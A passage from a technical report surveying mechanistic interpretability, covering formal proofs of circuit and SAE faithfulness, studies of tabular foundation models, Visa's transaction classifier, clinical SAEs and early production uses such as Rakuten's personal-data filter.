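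Researchers should report a circuit's results when the activations outside it are replaced with resampled values, with averages and with zeros, since a good score under only one of these methods may be due to the replacement values. They should also test exactly the circuit they propose. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common shortcut of keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected part could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

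*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends randomised networks as a baseline, and random circuits of equal size serve a similar purpose. For a learned direction, the natural comparison is patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning.

The method should work on models with known mechanisms, such as those in InterpBench or models with planted pathways. A positive control like the one in the Pythia study is especially useful when the main finding is that two circuits do not differ. Success on these models is only partly reassuring, because their mechanisms are simpler than those of pretrained language models. When Geng and colleagues compared search results under resampling, 8.7% of pairs were misranked on InterpBench and 18.0% on the language-model tasks.

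The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. The explanation of the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse transformer correctly predicted errors on very long nested lists. The three-step algorithm for the name task did less well on prompts that repeat both names, a gap that the circuit's 87% faithfulness score had not revealed.

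## Can an explanation of a network be proved correct?

The tests in the previous section all use a sample of inputs. If a circuit matches the network on 300 random inputs, it probably disagrees with it on fewer than about 1% of inputs drawn the same way. But the sample does not show where the disagreements are, and someone who searches for one may find it quickly. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs an adversary would choose. So far, researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of whole networks, on the gap between a circuit and its network, and on the gap between a layer and the SAE or transcoder that replaces it.

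### Compact proofs

Anyone can prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. This proof is exact but long, and it requires no understanding of the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove nearly as much with far less work. If it does, that is evidence that the understanding is correct.

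The researchers trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and only 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. A short explanation of how they work is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In the sequence 10, 20, 30, 31, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention and the 30 gets nearly all the rest.

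Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from the model's weights, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst possible values for the model's performance, and it counts an input as correct only if the model would still get it right with those values. This is a form of ablation that uses the worst possible replacement instead of zero or an average.

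| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Because attention computes a weighted average, a model with this architecture must be right on a sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones. These keep the original's largest and last numbers and use at most one other number from it. This leaves fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers to check.

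To go further, a program has to avoid looping over three numbers at once, which requires the full explanation. Suppose it needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only loop over two variables at a time. Adding the separate minimums of f and g can give an answer that is too low. For example, if f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and g is the reverse, the sum is always 10 but the separate minimums add up to 0. The averaging trick moves the average of g over z into f before taking the minimums, which here gives the correct 10. It works well only when g barely depends on z, and researchers can use the explanation to find the parts of the model that behave like that. Applying the trick doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

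A proved accuracy of 70% therefore measures how much of the model's success the explanation can account for with that much computation. The model may still be right on the other 30% of inputs. Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely, though in the clearest case the closeness of fit explained only 41% of the variation in tightness.

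The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If ten unexplained parts can each shift a result by 0.1, the worst case is a shift of 1, while random errors would typically partly cancel and leave about 0.3. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to use the worst case. The matrix that determines attention in these models is a product of four matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has a small error. When the researchers approximated the four matrices separately, the guaranteed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors cancel. If so, understanding everything that can be understood in a large network might still not give a useful bound.

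### Extensions to MLPs and competing explanations

The models in that study had no MLPs, which are usually the hardest part to explain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into and comes out of the MLP as waves of a few frequencies, without explaining how the MLP gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. For a frequency k and a possible answer c,

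∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school approximation of an integral.

This account makes a short proof possible. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so the width of each rectangle limits its error, and the limit on the total error can be calculated in one pass over the neurons instead of by running the network on every input. The proved upper limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3–5%. The account is probably right, since the actual error is so small, but Yip and colleagues could not efficiently prove how far errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

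Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had explained such networks with different algorithms. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that accounts for the observations behind both.

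Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The explanation implies that this network treats all pairs of inputs alike, so a single run gives the margin by which the correct answer wins. The program then computes an upper bound on the gap between the real network's outputs and the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. This check does not rely on the explanation being true, because a false explanation would produce a large gap.

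The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. One of the earlier explanations, which groups the reorderings into families, gave a bound of 0% for every network.

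Interventions had not exposed this weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier study's interventions on a network to which the older explanation could not apply, the results still supported that explanation. A tight bound supports an explanation more strongly than such results do. A poor bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have turned a good idea into a needlessly pessimistic program. The older explanation contained true observations that its 0% bound does not reflect.

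### Circuits with guarantees

Compact proofs bound the accuracy of the full model, whereas Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays close to its network, under the two definitions given at the start of this report. Input robustness requires the circuit to stay close for every input in a region while the parts outside the circuit are fixed. Patching robustness lets those parts vary.

In the earlier example with units P and Q, the circuits {P} and {Q} each pass as long as the unit outside the circuit stays at zero. Under patching robustness, that unit can also be 1 when the input is 0. Each circuit then outputs 1 where the network outputs 0, so both fail.

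To check either condition, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use existing verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. They start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, keeping a removal only if the software can still prove the guarantee. For comparison, they ran the same search but tested each removal on three sample images instead of requiring a proof, then used the software to check whether the resulting circuits met the guarantees. The table shows how many of these circuits did.

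| Task | Parts in the network | Input robustness | Patching robustness, found with zeros | Patching robustness, found with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

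Between 53.5% and 90.5% of the sampled circuits failed the input robustness test, and between 36.7% and 66.7% failed the patching robustness test. The circuits found with proofs pass by construction and are similar in size. For input robustness, they had only about one to three more parts on average than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits may have been nearly right. Finding a proved circuit took 3 to 90 minutes on average, depending on the task and the guarantee, compared with less than a second for a sampled one.

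The failure rates depend heavily on the size of the region. On the digits, 46% of sampled circuits passed when each pixel could change by 0.005, and none passed at 0.05. The proved circuits at 0.05 kept an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons, so they hardly simplify the network. Anyone reporting a guarantee therefore has to say how large the region is and why that size matters.

A useful circuit should also have no unnecessary parts, but a search that removes one part at a time can't guarantee this. For example, a network might compute r − s + t, where r, s and t all equal the input x. If ablation sets a part to zero, removing any one of the three changes the output, so the search keeps them all. But t alone gives the right output, because r and s cancel. The search fails because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In this case, adding r to t changes the output from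 x to 2x.

Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotonic test, the simple search always ends with a circuit that would fail the test if any group of parts were removed. They prove that requiring input and patching robustness together gives a monotonic test, provided that the patching region includes the input region and the network can reach every combination of values that its parts can reach separately. The last condition is demanding, since even two units that always have the same value violate it.

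A circuit from which nothing more can be removed may still not be the smallest one that works. To find a minimum size, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal makes every circuit fail. Any working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, which limits how small it can be. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit found by the simple search was exactly the minimum size, so it was provably the smallest.

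*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This addresses the worry that a circuit depends on the particular examples used to find it, but the search could still return the same wrong circuit each time.

### Certifying SAEs and transcoders

Language models are too large for these methods, but their layers can be checked one at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far an SAE or transcoder can stray from the layer it stands in for. They call it δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if, for every h in H,

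‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an SAE, or

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder TC.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference in any single coordinate.

In the lending example, the transcoder that imitated network B matched it exactly on the four binary inputs, so it is δ-equivalent to B there with δ = 0. The mismatch shows up over all values between 0 and 1, where the smallest possible δ is 0.5. But δ-equivalence compares only layer outputs. A transcoder that computes ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) matches B exactly over the whole range, even though it starts from low debt and cancels the approval if income is unsteady, while B starts from income.

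To choose H, Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia, recorded the model's activations at one word in each version, and used the smallest box that contains them all. An automated attack then searched the box for the point that caused the largest change in the list of the 20 most active features. The next table shows the overlap between the old and new lists, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in the two lists together, so 1 means no change and 0.33 means that half of the 20 remained.

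| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

The worst case was GPT-2's SAE, where the overlap in the least stable layer fell to 0.27 after a single synonym and 0.05 after a full rephrasing. Ordinary paraphrases reduce the overlap less than this, because the box also contains many combinations of values that none of the paraphrases produced, and the attack could use any of them.

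A change in features also doesn't prove that the SAE is at fault. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Stability isn't enough either, because an SAE that showed the same features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. This is why Ladner and Althoff also measure δ.

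An attack and verification software bound the smallest valid δ from both sides. The attack finds a point with a large error, so δ must be at least that large, and the software proves an upper limit on the error anywhere in the box. For GPT-2's SAE, the proved limit was below 1 at layer 1 and rose in later layers. The errors found by the attack also rose, so the software's imprecision does not fully explain the increase.

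Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of errors possible within each box, which lowered the median proved bound by about 90%. The fine-tuned SAE also used an average of 13.9 features per input instead of 74.4, though it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well. With boxes of a fixed size, fine-tuning reduced the bound by 40% to 70% at the three larger sizes but nearly tripled it at the smallest.

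Even after retraining the SAE, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The proof computes the lowest value a feature can take and counts the other features that could reach it. If there are fewer than 20, the feature must stay in the top 20. The other 17 or 18 may often stay there in practice, but nobody can guarantee it. Since the retrained SAE is much closer to the model, the researchers attribute much of this instability to GPT-2 itself.

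### Model size and the meaning of labels

The largest open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over ten million times as many as the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, but notes that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Hadad and colleagues' digit network has 10,479 parameters, and they report that verification software still has difficulty with transformers of any kind.

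Ladner and Althoff check each layer separately, which lets them handle models much closer to practical sizes, from 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A typical check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that everything one block can output lies inside the box already checked for the next block, which they cannot yet do. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box they checked is about five times too small.

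Larger computers and better software would not show whether the human-readable labels are right. The definition of δ-equivalence does not involve feature labels, so the same proof would still be valid if someone swapped the labels of two features. To prove that a feature detects, say, requests for dangerous information, someone would first have to define that category precisely enough for software to check. "The largest of four numbers" has such a definition, which is one reason these proofs began with that task. An SAE may also lack a feature for the property an auditor cares about, in which case its list of active features would omit that property even if every label were accurate.

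## How far has the approach reached tabular models in finance and medicine?

Most circuit studies so far have used language models. Credit files, payments and patient records usually come as tables, and the usual models for tables are not neural networks. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company Visa, describes tree ensembles combined with hand-designed input features as the dominant solution for tabular prediction, partly because these models are efficient to train, update and inspect.

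A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether an applicant's debt exceeds a certain amount. Anyone with a copy of the ensemble can inspect every test, but there are too many to read. Circuit methods don't help, because in a standard ensemble no tree uses another tree's output, so there is no chain of activations to patch.

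SHAP needs only a model's outputs, so it works on ensembles too. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) describes interpretability methods for health-record models as mostly post-hoc (applied to a finished model from outside) and names SHAP first. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) likewise finds that work on tabular models mostly concerns post-hoc feature importance. Both papers describe the research literature, and neither surveys how lenders or hospitals explain the models they run.

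### Tabular foundation models

Mechanistic methods apply when a neural network replaces the trees. Much of this work studies tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that predict labels for new rows of a table from labelled example rows, without further training. A lender could give such a model a thousand past loans with their outcomes, add a new application, and get a prediction in one run. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) reports that these models dominate benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables, but that methods for studying their internals lag behind those for language and vision.

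*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models. The researchers work at the bank Morgan Stanley, but nearly all of the 49 classification datasets they used were public. The datasets covered subjects such as credit applications, diabetes and breast cancer, and none had more than about 2,000 rows.

TabPFNv2 treats every cell of the table as a token. Its attention alternates between comparing rows within a column and columns within a row. Mitra works similarly, but it keeps the labels in a separate slot and has no information about column order. TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector and then compares whole rows.

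### A vote and a class average

For each model, Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would reproduce its predictions from its activations. They called a rule faithful if it met four conditions:

1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. It agrees with the model on the class of held-out rows well beyond chance (κ of at least 0.8).
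4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The rule for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote at layer 9, where the layers run from 0 to 11. Let α_i^(h) be the attention weight that head h gives to labelled row i when the model processes a new row. The predicted probability of class c is then

p(c) = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_i α_i^(h) · [y_i = c],

where H is the number of heads (six) and [y_i = c] is 1 if row i has label c and 0 otherwise. Suppose the heads give average weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three past borrowers, and only the second defaulted. The rule predicts a default with probability 0.2.

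The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. The correlation was highest with two classes (0.93) and lowest with ten (0.80). When the researchers gave every labelled row the same attention weight at layer 9, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

The model therefore needs the attention pattern at layer 9, but it may need much else. Biloš and colleagues report that removing the MLP from any one block reduced accuracy to about the same level. They also think that the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 contribute to predictions when there are many classes.

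TabICLv2 has no such sharply focused layer. Its rule averages the final vectors of the labelled rows within each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average, called the class's prototype. Making attention uniform in any single block that the researchers tested lowered accuracy by only a few points, while doing so in all twelve blocks lowered it by 29 points. No simple rule reproduced the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers instead of classes.

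The researchers also applied each rule to the other models. The next table gives the accuracy of each combination, along with a third rule that takes the majority label of the five nearest labelled rows. (The unaltered models' accuracy varies slightly between experiments.)

| Model | Its own predictions | Weighted vote | Nearest class average | Five nearest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% | 54.7% |
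| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 78.9% |

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are almost equally accurate but clearly store their answers in different forms, a difference that comparing their outputs would not reveal.

The table also gives two reasons for caution. First, the five nearest rows reproduce TabICLv2's accuracy slightly better than the class average does, so accuracy alone does not favour the prototype rule. Second, Biloš and colleagues do not count the vote as faithful for Mitra because it falls 4.5 points short of the model's accuracy, but the shortfall for TabPFNv2 is larger, at 5.0 points. They report that all four conditions held on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. A few datasets with very large gaps could explain why TabPFNv2 passes on most datasets but falls short on average.

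### What kind of explanation these rules are

Biloš and colleagues call the rules surrogates and say that they are "not claims about internal computation". The rules take the network's activations as inputs, where LIME would use the words or columns. The interventions show that the parts named in the rule matter, but not that the network itself counts votes or compares averages.

The researchers used the rules to predict which changes to the labelled rows should damage a model that relies on such comparisons, and tested those changes on 24 of the datasets. The two changes aimed most directly at the rules lowered the performance of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than that of an ordinary small network trained on the same altered rows. But each change affected the two models by similar amounts, although the researchers had designed one around the vote and the other around the prototypes. The result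 is stronger evidence that both models depend on similarity between rows than it is for either specific rule.

The finding about column order is more directly useful. A credit decision should not depend on whether income comes before or after debt, yet reordering the columns changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Biloš and colleagues traced this to particular parameters that encode position. TabPFNv2 processes columns in pairs, and setting one weight matrix to zero made its predictions exactly independent of the order within and between pairs, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark. Unlike the finding about the vote, this independence follows from the structure of the edited network, so it doesn't rest on a sample of rows.

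### Where the prediction forms

Studies differ on how early tabular models reach an answer. Biloš and colleagues trained linear probes on TabPFNv2 to predict the class. The probes' accuracy stayed below about 52% up to layer 8, then jumped from 47% to 78% at layer 9. Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of six models, including TabPFNv2, and got good predictions from early layers of all six. The studies used different datasets and measures, but both could be right. An early layer may contain the answer in a form that a trained decoder can extract and a linear probe can't, in which case the layer where the answer appears depends partly on the method used to read it.

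Gupta, Sethi and Kumar probed TabPFN v2 on arithmetic, where they knew the correct intermediate steps. On z = a·b + c, a linear probe recovered the product a·b better from the middle layers than from the last one, as one would expect if the model first multiplied and then added. But the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they did not test whether the model uses the product it appears to store.

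Another of their experiments shows how a successful probe can mislead. They tried to read the coefficients of a linear formula from the model's activations. The probes failed when the activations came from separate runs with different formulas, but succeeded when the researchers merged all the data into one table with an extra column marking which formula applied. They suspect that the successful probes identified which formula a row belonged to and did not read the coefficients.

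Balef and colleagues intervened by skipping, repeating and swapping whole layers. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the following layers often made up for the loss, much like the self-repair in language models. They also trained a small model with six layers and another with one layer that runs six times, and the two performed almost identically. An ordinary model does not necessarily work like the single-layer one, but if its layers do largely overlapping work, looking for a separate job for each may be a mistake. They leave the study of neurons and circuits to future work.

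In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used patching and ablation to examine individual attention heads in TabPFN-2.5. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads for comparing features. Their evidence comes from two synthetic datasets, one again with the target a·b + c and the other with 50 input features and the square of their sum as the target.

On the first task, ablating head 2 in layer 0 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any head numbered 0 or 1. On the second task, head 2 in layer 16 had the largest effect, 0.074. Heads are numbered separately in each layer, so these are two different heads with separate weights, although the researchers describe them as one dominant head whose layer shifts with the task. The firmer result is that the layer-0 head mattered on both tasks, since ablating it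 also had an effect of 0.066 on the second.

The patching results were less consistent. On the first task, restoring clean values in head 2 helped most at layer 6, not layer 0. On the second, restoring them in some late heads moved the output further from the clean result. Restoring any whole layer fully recovered the clean output, but this would happen in any network of this kind, because everything after the layer depends only on the restored values.

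They also tried to steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, as researchers do with language models. A direction computed on one set of rows had almost no effect on other sets. They attribute this to the model inferring each task afresh from the labelled rows, which may leave no fixed direction that represents the task. They present the finding as preliminary and acknowledge that two synthetic datasets cannot establish general properties of TabPFN-2.5.

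### Visa's transaction classifier

Dou and colleagues at Visa instead turned a language model into a classifier. They wrote out each payment record as 600 to 1,300 tokens of text and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on billions of labelled records. The model predicts one more token, 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. The researchers don't disclose what the positive class is, but they say it is extremely rare.

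On records from a later period, the model found 38.3% of the positive cases at a fixed false-alarm rate, compared with 37.5% for Visa's production model. Averaging the two models' scores raised this to 45.9%, so the models evidently catch partly different cases. Two popular kinds of tree ensemble found 6.5% and 8.1%. TabICLv2 found 4.0%, although it had only 800,000 labelled records and no training on Visa's data. Visa ran these tests offline, on a test set made for the study, and the researchers warn that the absolute figures do not reflect real-world performance.

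Their first step in explaining the predictions was to swap the value of one field in a record, leave the others alone, and measure how much the predicted probability of the positive class changed. The table shows the average probability before and after some of the swaps with the largest effects. The percentages are the share of positive cases among training records with that product code, after the researchers had removed many of the negative records.

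| Swap | Records that were positive | Records that were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Product code: 0.24% to 33% | 0.412 → 0.837 | 0.036 → 0.240 |
| Product code: 33% to 0% | 0.753 → 0.191 | 0.167 → 0.012 |
| Lowest to highest amount band | 0.764 → 0.863 | 0.157 → 0.606 |
| Highest to lowest amount band | 0.674 → 0.533 | 0.170 → 0.126 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model treats the product code like an entry in a lookup table of past rates. It seems to treat amounts differently. Moving a record to a higher amount band raised its score, even though the bands had similar positive rates in training, between 30% and 37%. The researchers suggest that the language model may have learned to associate large amounts with the positive class during its original training on text, since general-purpose models showed the same tendency.

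Larger amounts may still have predicted the positive class among otherwise similar records, despite the similar overall rates, and the model could have learned this from Visa's data. "Lookup table" describes how the model responds to swapped inputs, and no one has found such a table inside the network. Dou and colleagues add that a swap can produce an unrealistic record, and that its effect on the score is not the effect of changing the underlying transaction.

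To study the inside of the network, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the label from the residual stream after each layer, using 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative records. In the intact model, the probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth. They then mean-ablated one attention head or one MLP at a time. Ablating the MLP in layer 0 or layer 1 made the accuracy level off within two or three layers. No other single ablation had a comparable effect.

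Dou and colleagues call each head and MLP a circuit, but they did not trace a path from the input to the decision. They located two parts that matter early on. Those parts might do something specific to the positive class, or they might do general text processing that all later parts need. The second explanation fits a wider pattern, because Biloš and colleagues also found that one early block mattered far more than any other in each of their three models.

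It is also unclear whether Dou and colleagues' ablations destroyed information or only changed its form, because they do not say whether they retrained their probes. When Biloš and colleagues removed a key early block from TabICLv2, a probe trained on the intact model scored 55.5% on the vectors entering the main transformer, but a probe retrained after the removal scored 75.2%. Most of the information was still there, in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use. Dou and colleagues leave activation patching to future work, though it could show how the early MLPs influence the prediction.

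### Sparse autoencoders on patient records

In medicine, researchers have mostly tried SAEs. Sainsbury and colleagues trained them on FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that processes a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as a high potassium result or a new drug. Each SAE has 3,072 features, of which 16 are active at a time. Almost half the features in the input layer responded to a single kind of event, but by layer 6 a typical feature responded to about 30. One layer 6 feature combined a raised marker of heart damage with a high white blood cell count, and it predicted death better than any other single feature.

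The researchers then used the same simple classifier to predict deaths from either the SAE features or the model's original activations. With complete records, the SAE features did better on every dataset. But complete records contain events from shortly before death, such as orders for comfort care, that reveal the outcome, a problem called data leakage. To exclude it, the researchers used only the first 48 hours of intensive care records. For outpatients, they used the first year of records to predict deaths within three years. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows a baseline that only counts events.

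| Dataset | Records used | SAE features | Original activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (intensive care) | Complete | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | Complete | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | Complete | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

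Without the leakage, the SAE features lost their advantage on every dataset. The remaining difference on eICU is small. On MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, the SAE features did worse than even simple event counts, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered. The INSPECT comparison is based on only 41 deaths.

The features were also unstable. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the SAE three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the layer-6 features reappeared. A doctor who had learned to rely on the feature for heart damage might not find it after the SAE was retrained.

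They also tested whether particular features affect the model's behaviour. The drug warfarin slows blood clotting, which raises a laboratory value called INR, and FlatASCEND partly reproduces this when it generates patient histories. The researchers removed features associated with high INR and measured how much the simulated effect of warfarin changed. To keep the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result, they added only the difference made by the removal:

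h′ = h + W_dec(f′ − f),

where h is the original activation, f the feature values and f′ the same values with the chosen features set to zero. This reduced the noise by a factor of about 86. Even so, in none of the four experiments did removing the INR features have an effect outside the range that removing random features produced.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built the structure of medical data into the SAE. Each feature covers a few clinical variables during certain time windows, so one might represent several hours of low blood pressure in a patient receiving a drug that raises it. A second network selects the features that drive a given prediction. They applied the method to five models of intensive-care stays, using the research databases MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

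The paper tested faithfulness by replacing the measurements that an explanation marked as most important with the nearest other values from the same patient, and recording how much the prediction changed. Its method beat integrated gradients and the other attribution methods on four of the five models. On the fifth, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.071 for the best alternative, apparently because that model mixes the variables together too much.

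The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they trained the selecting network to find features whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what the score measures. That training goal can't fully explain the result, though, because the same selection procedure did much worse on the model's raw activations.

Four clinicians rated 30 feature labels written by a language model at 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5 for plausibility. Clinicians also tended to prefer written explanations based on the SAE features to ones based on integrated gradients for their reasoning about clinical concepts and their usefulness, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. Much of the preference came from the labels, since the SAE explanations were no longer clearly preferred without them. As with the written explanations from GPT-4, readers may be responding mainly to how sensible the text sounds.

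### Autoencoders for tables

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings about variational autoencoders (VAEs) carry over from one kind of data to another. A VAE compresses each input into a few internal variables and then reconstructs it. Analysts use VAEs on tables to fill in missing values, detect anomalies and generate synthetic records. The researchers trained five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, three times each, and compared their internal structure.

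For one of their measures, Roy and colleagues changed a single internal variable and recorded how much the reconstruction changed. Earlier work on images had moved every variable between −3 and 3. For a variable with a standard deviation of 0.1, that range extends 30 standard deviations from its centre, far beyond the values the variable takes in practice. In a roughly linear network, the measured effect is then ten times too large. Roy and colleagues therefore scaled the range to each variable's normal spread.

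With this correction, the popular β-VAE had an average effect of 0.133 on images but only 0.043 on tables. The effect was lower where the VAE reconstructed its input badly (r = −0.886), so the weak causal effects may be due to the model fitting the data poorly. Circuits in the tabular VAEs were also about half as modular, meaning their internal variables were less neatly divided among groups of input features.

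Advice from the image domain about which type of VAE to choose did not transfer to tabular data, but the interventions still worked once the researchers had adjusted them. The paper's title says more broadly that image-domain interpretability "fails" on tabular data. Because the study used only one image dataset, some of the difference could be due to that dataset.

### Live decisions

None of these studies describes a bank, insurer or hospital that relies on circuit explanations for live decisions. Visa's classifier comes closest to business use, but it was only tested offline, and the ablations did not explain any single decision. Morgan Stanley's researchers studied small benchmark datasets, and both clinical SAE studies analysed existing records without using the explanations in patient care. Institutions could use such explanations internally without publishing anything, so the research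 literature cannot rule out that some do.

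## How far has the approach reached language systems in use?

At least two companies use the internals of language models in systems that serve real users. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses them to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its own models. Neither use depends on a circuit. In lending, hiring and medicine, the published studies seem to use existing records or constructed examples and to involve no decisions about real applicants or patients.

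| Case | What it rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten's filter for personal data | Probe on SAE features | Live use |
| Anthropic's production monitors | Text generated from activations | Live use |
| Audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | Text generated from activations | Used before release |
| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One direction, subtracted from activations | Used before release |
| Fair-lending text in GPT-2 small | Attention heads found by patching | Study |
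| Financial tasks at Barclays | Patching in GPT-2, SAE features in Gemma | Study |
| Investment choices and stock news | SAE features in Gemma-2 | Study |
| Interview decisions | Directions for race and gender | Study |
| Hospital discharge notes | SAE features in Qwen and Gemma | Study |
| Alzheimer's classification | Attributions to SAE features | Study |

None of these is a pilot in the usual sense of a supervised trial on a limited number of real decisions. Only the two studies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, use circuit methods.

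### Personal data at Rakuten

People who write to Rakuten's agents sometimes include names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, which Rakuten wanted to remove before processing the messages further. Goodfire, the interpretability company that supplied the method, describes a filter for this in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The article has co-authors from Rakuten, but there seems to be no separate joint paper or independent evaluation, so all the figures are Goodfire's.

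The filter has three stages:

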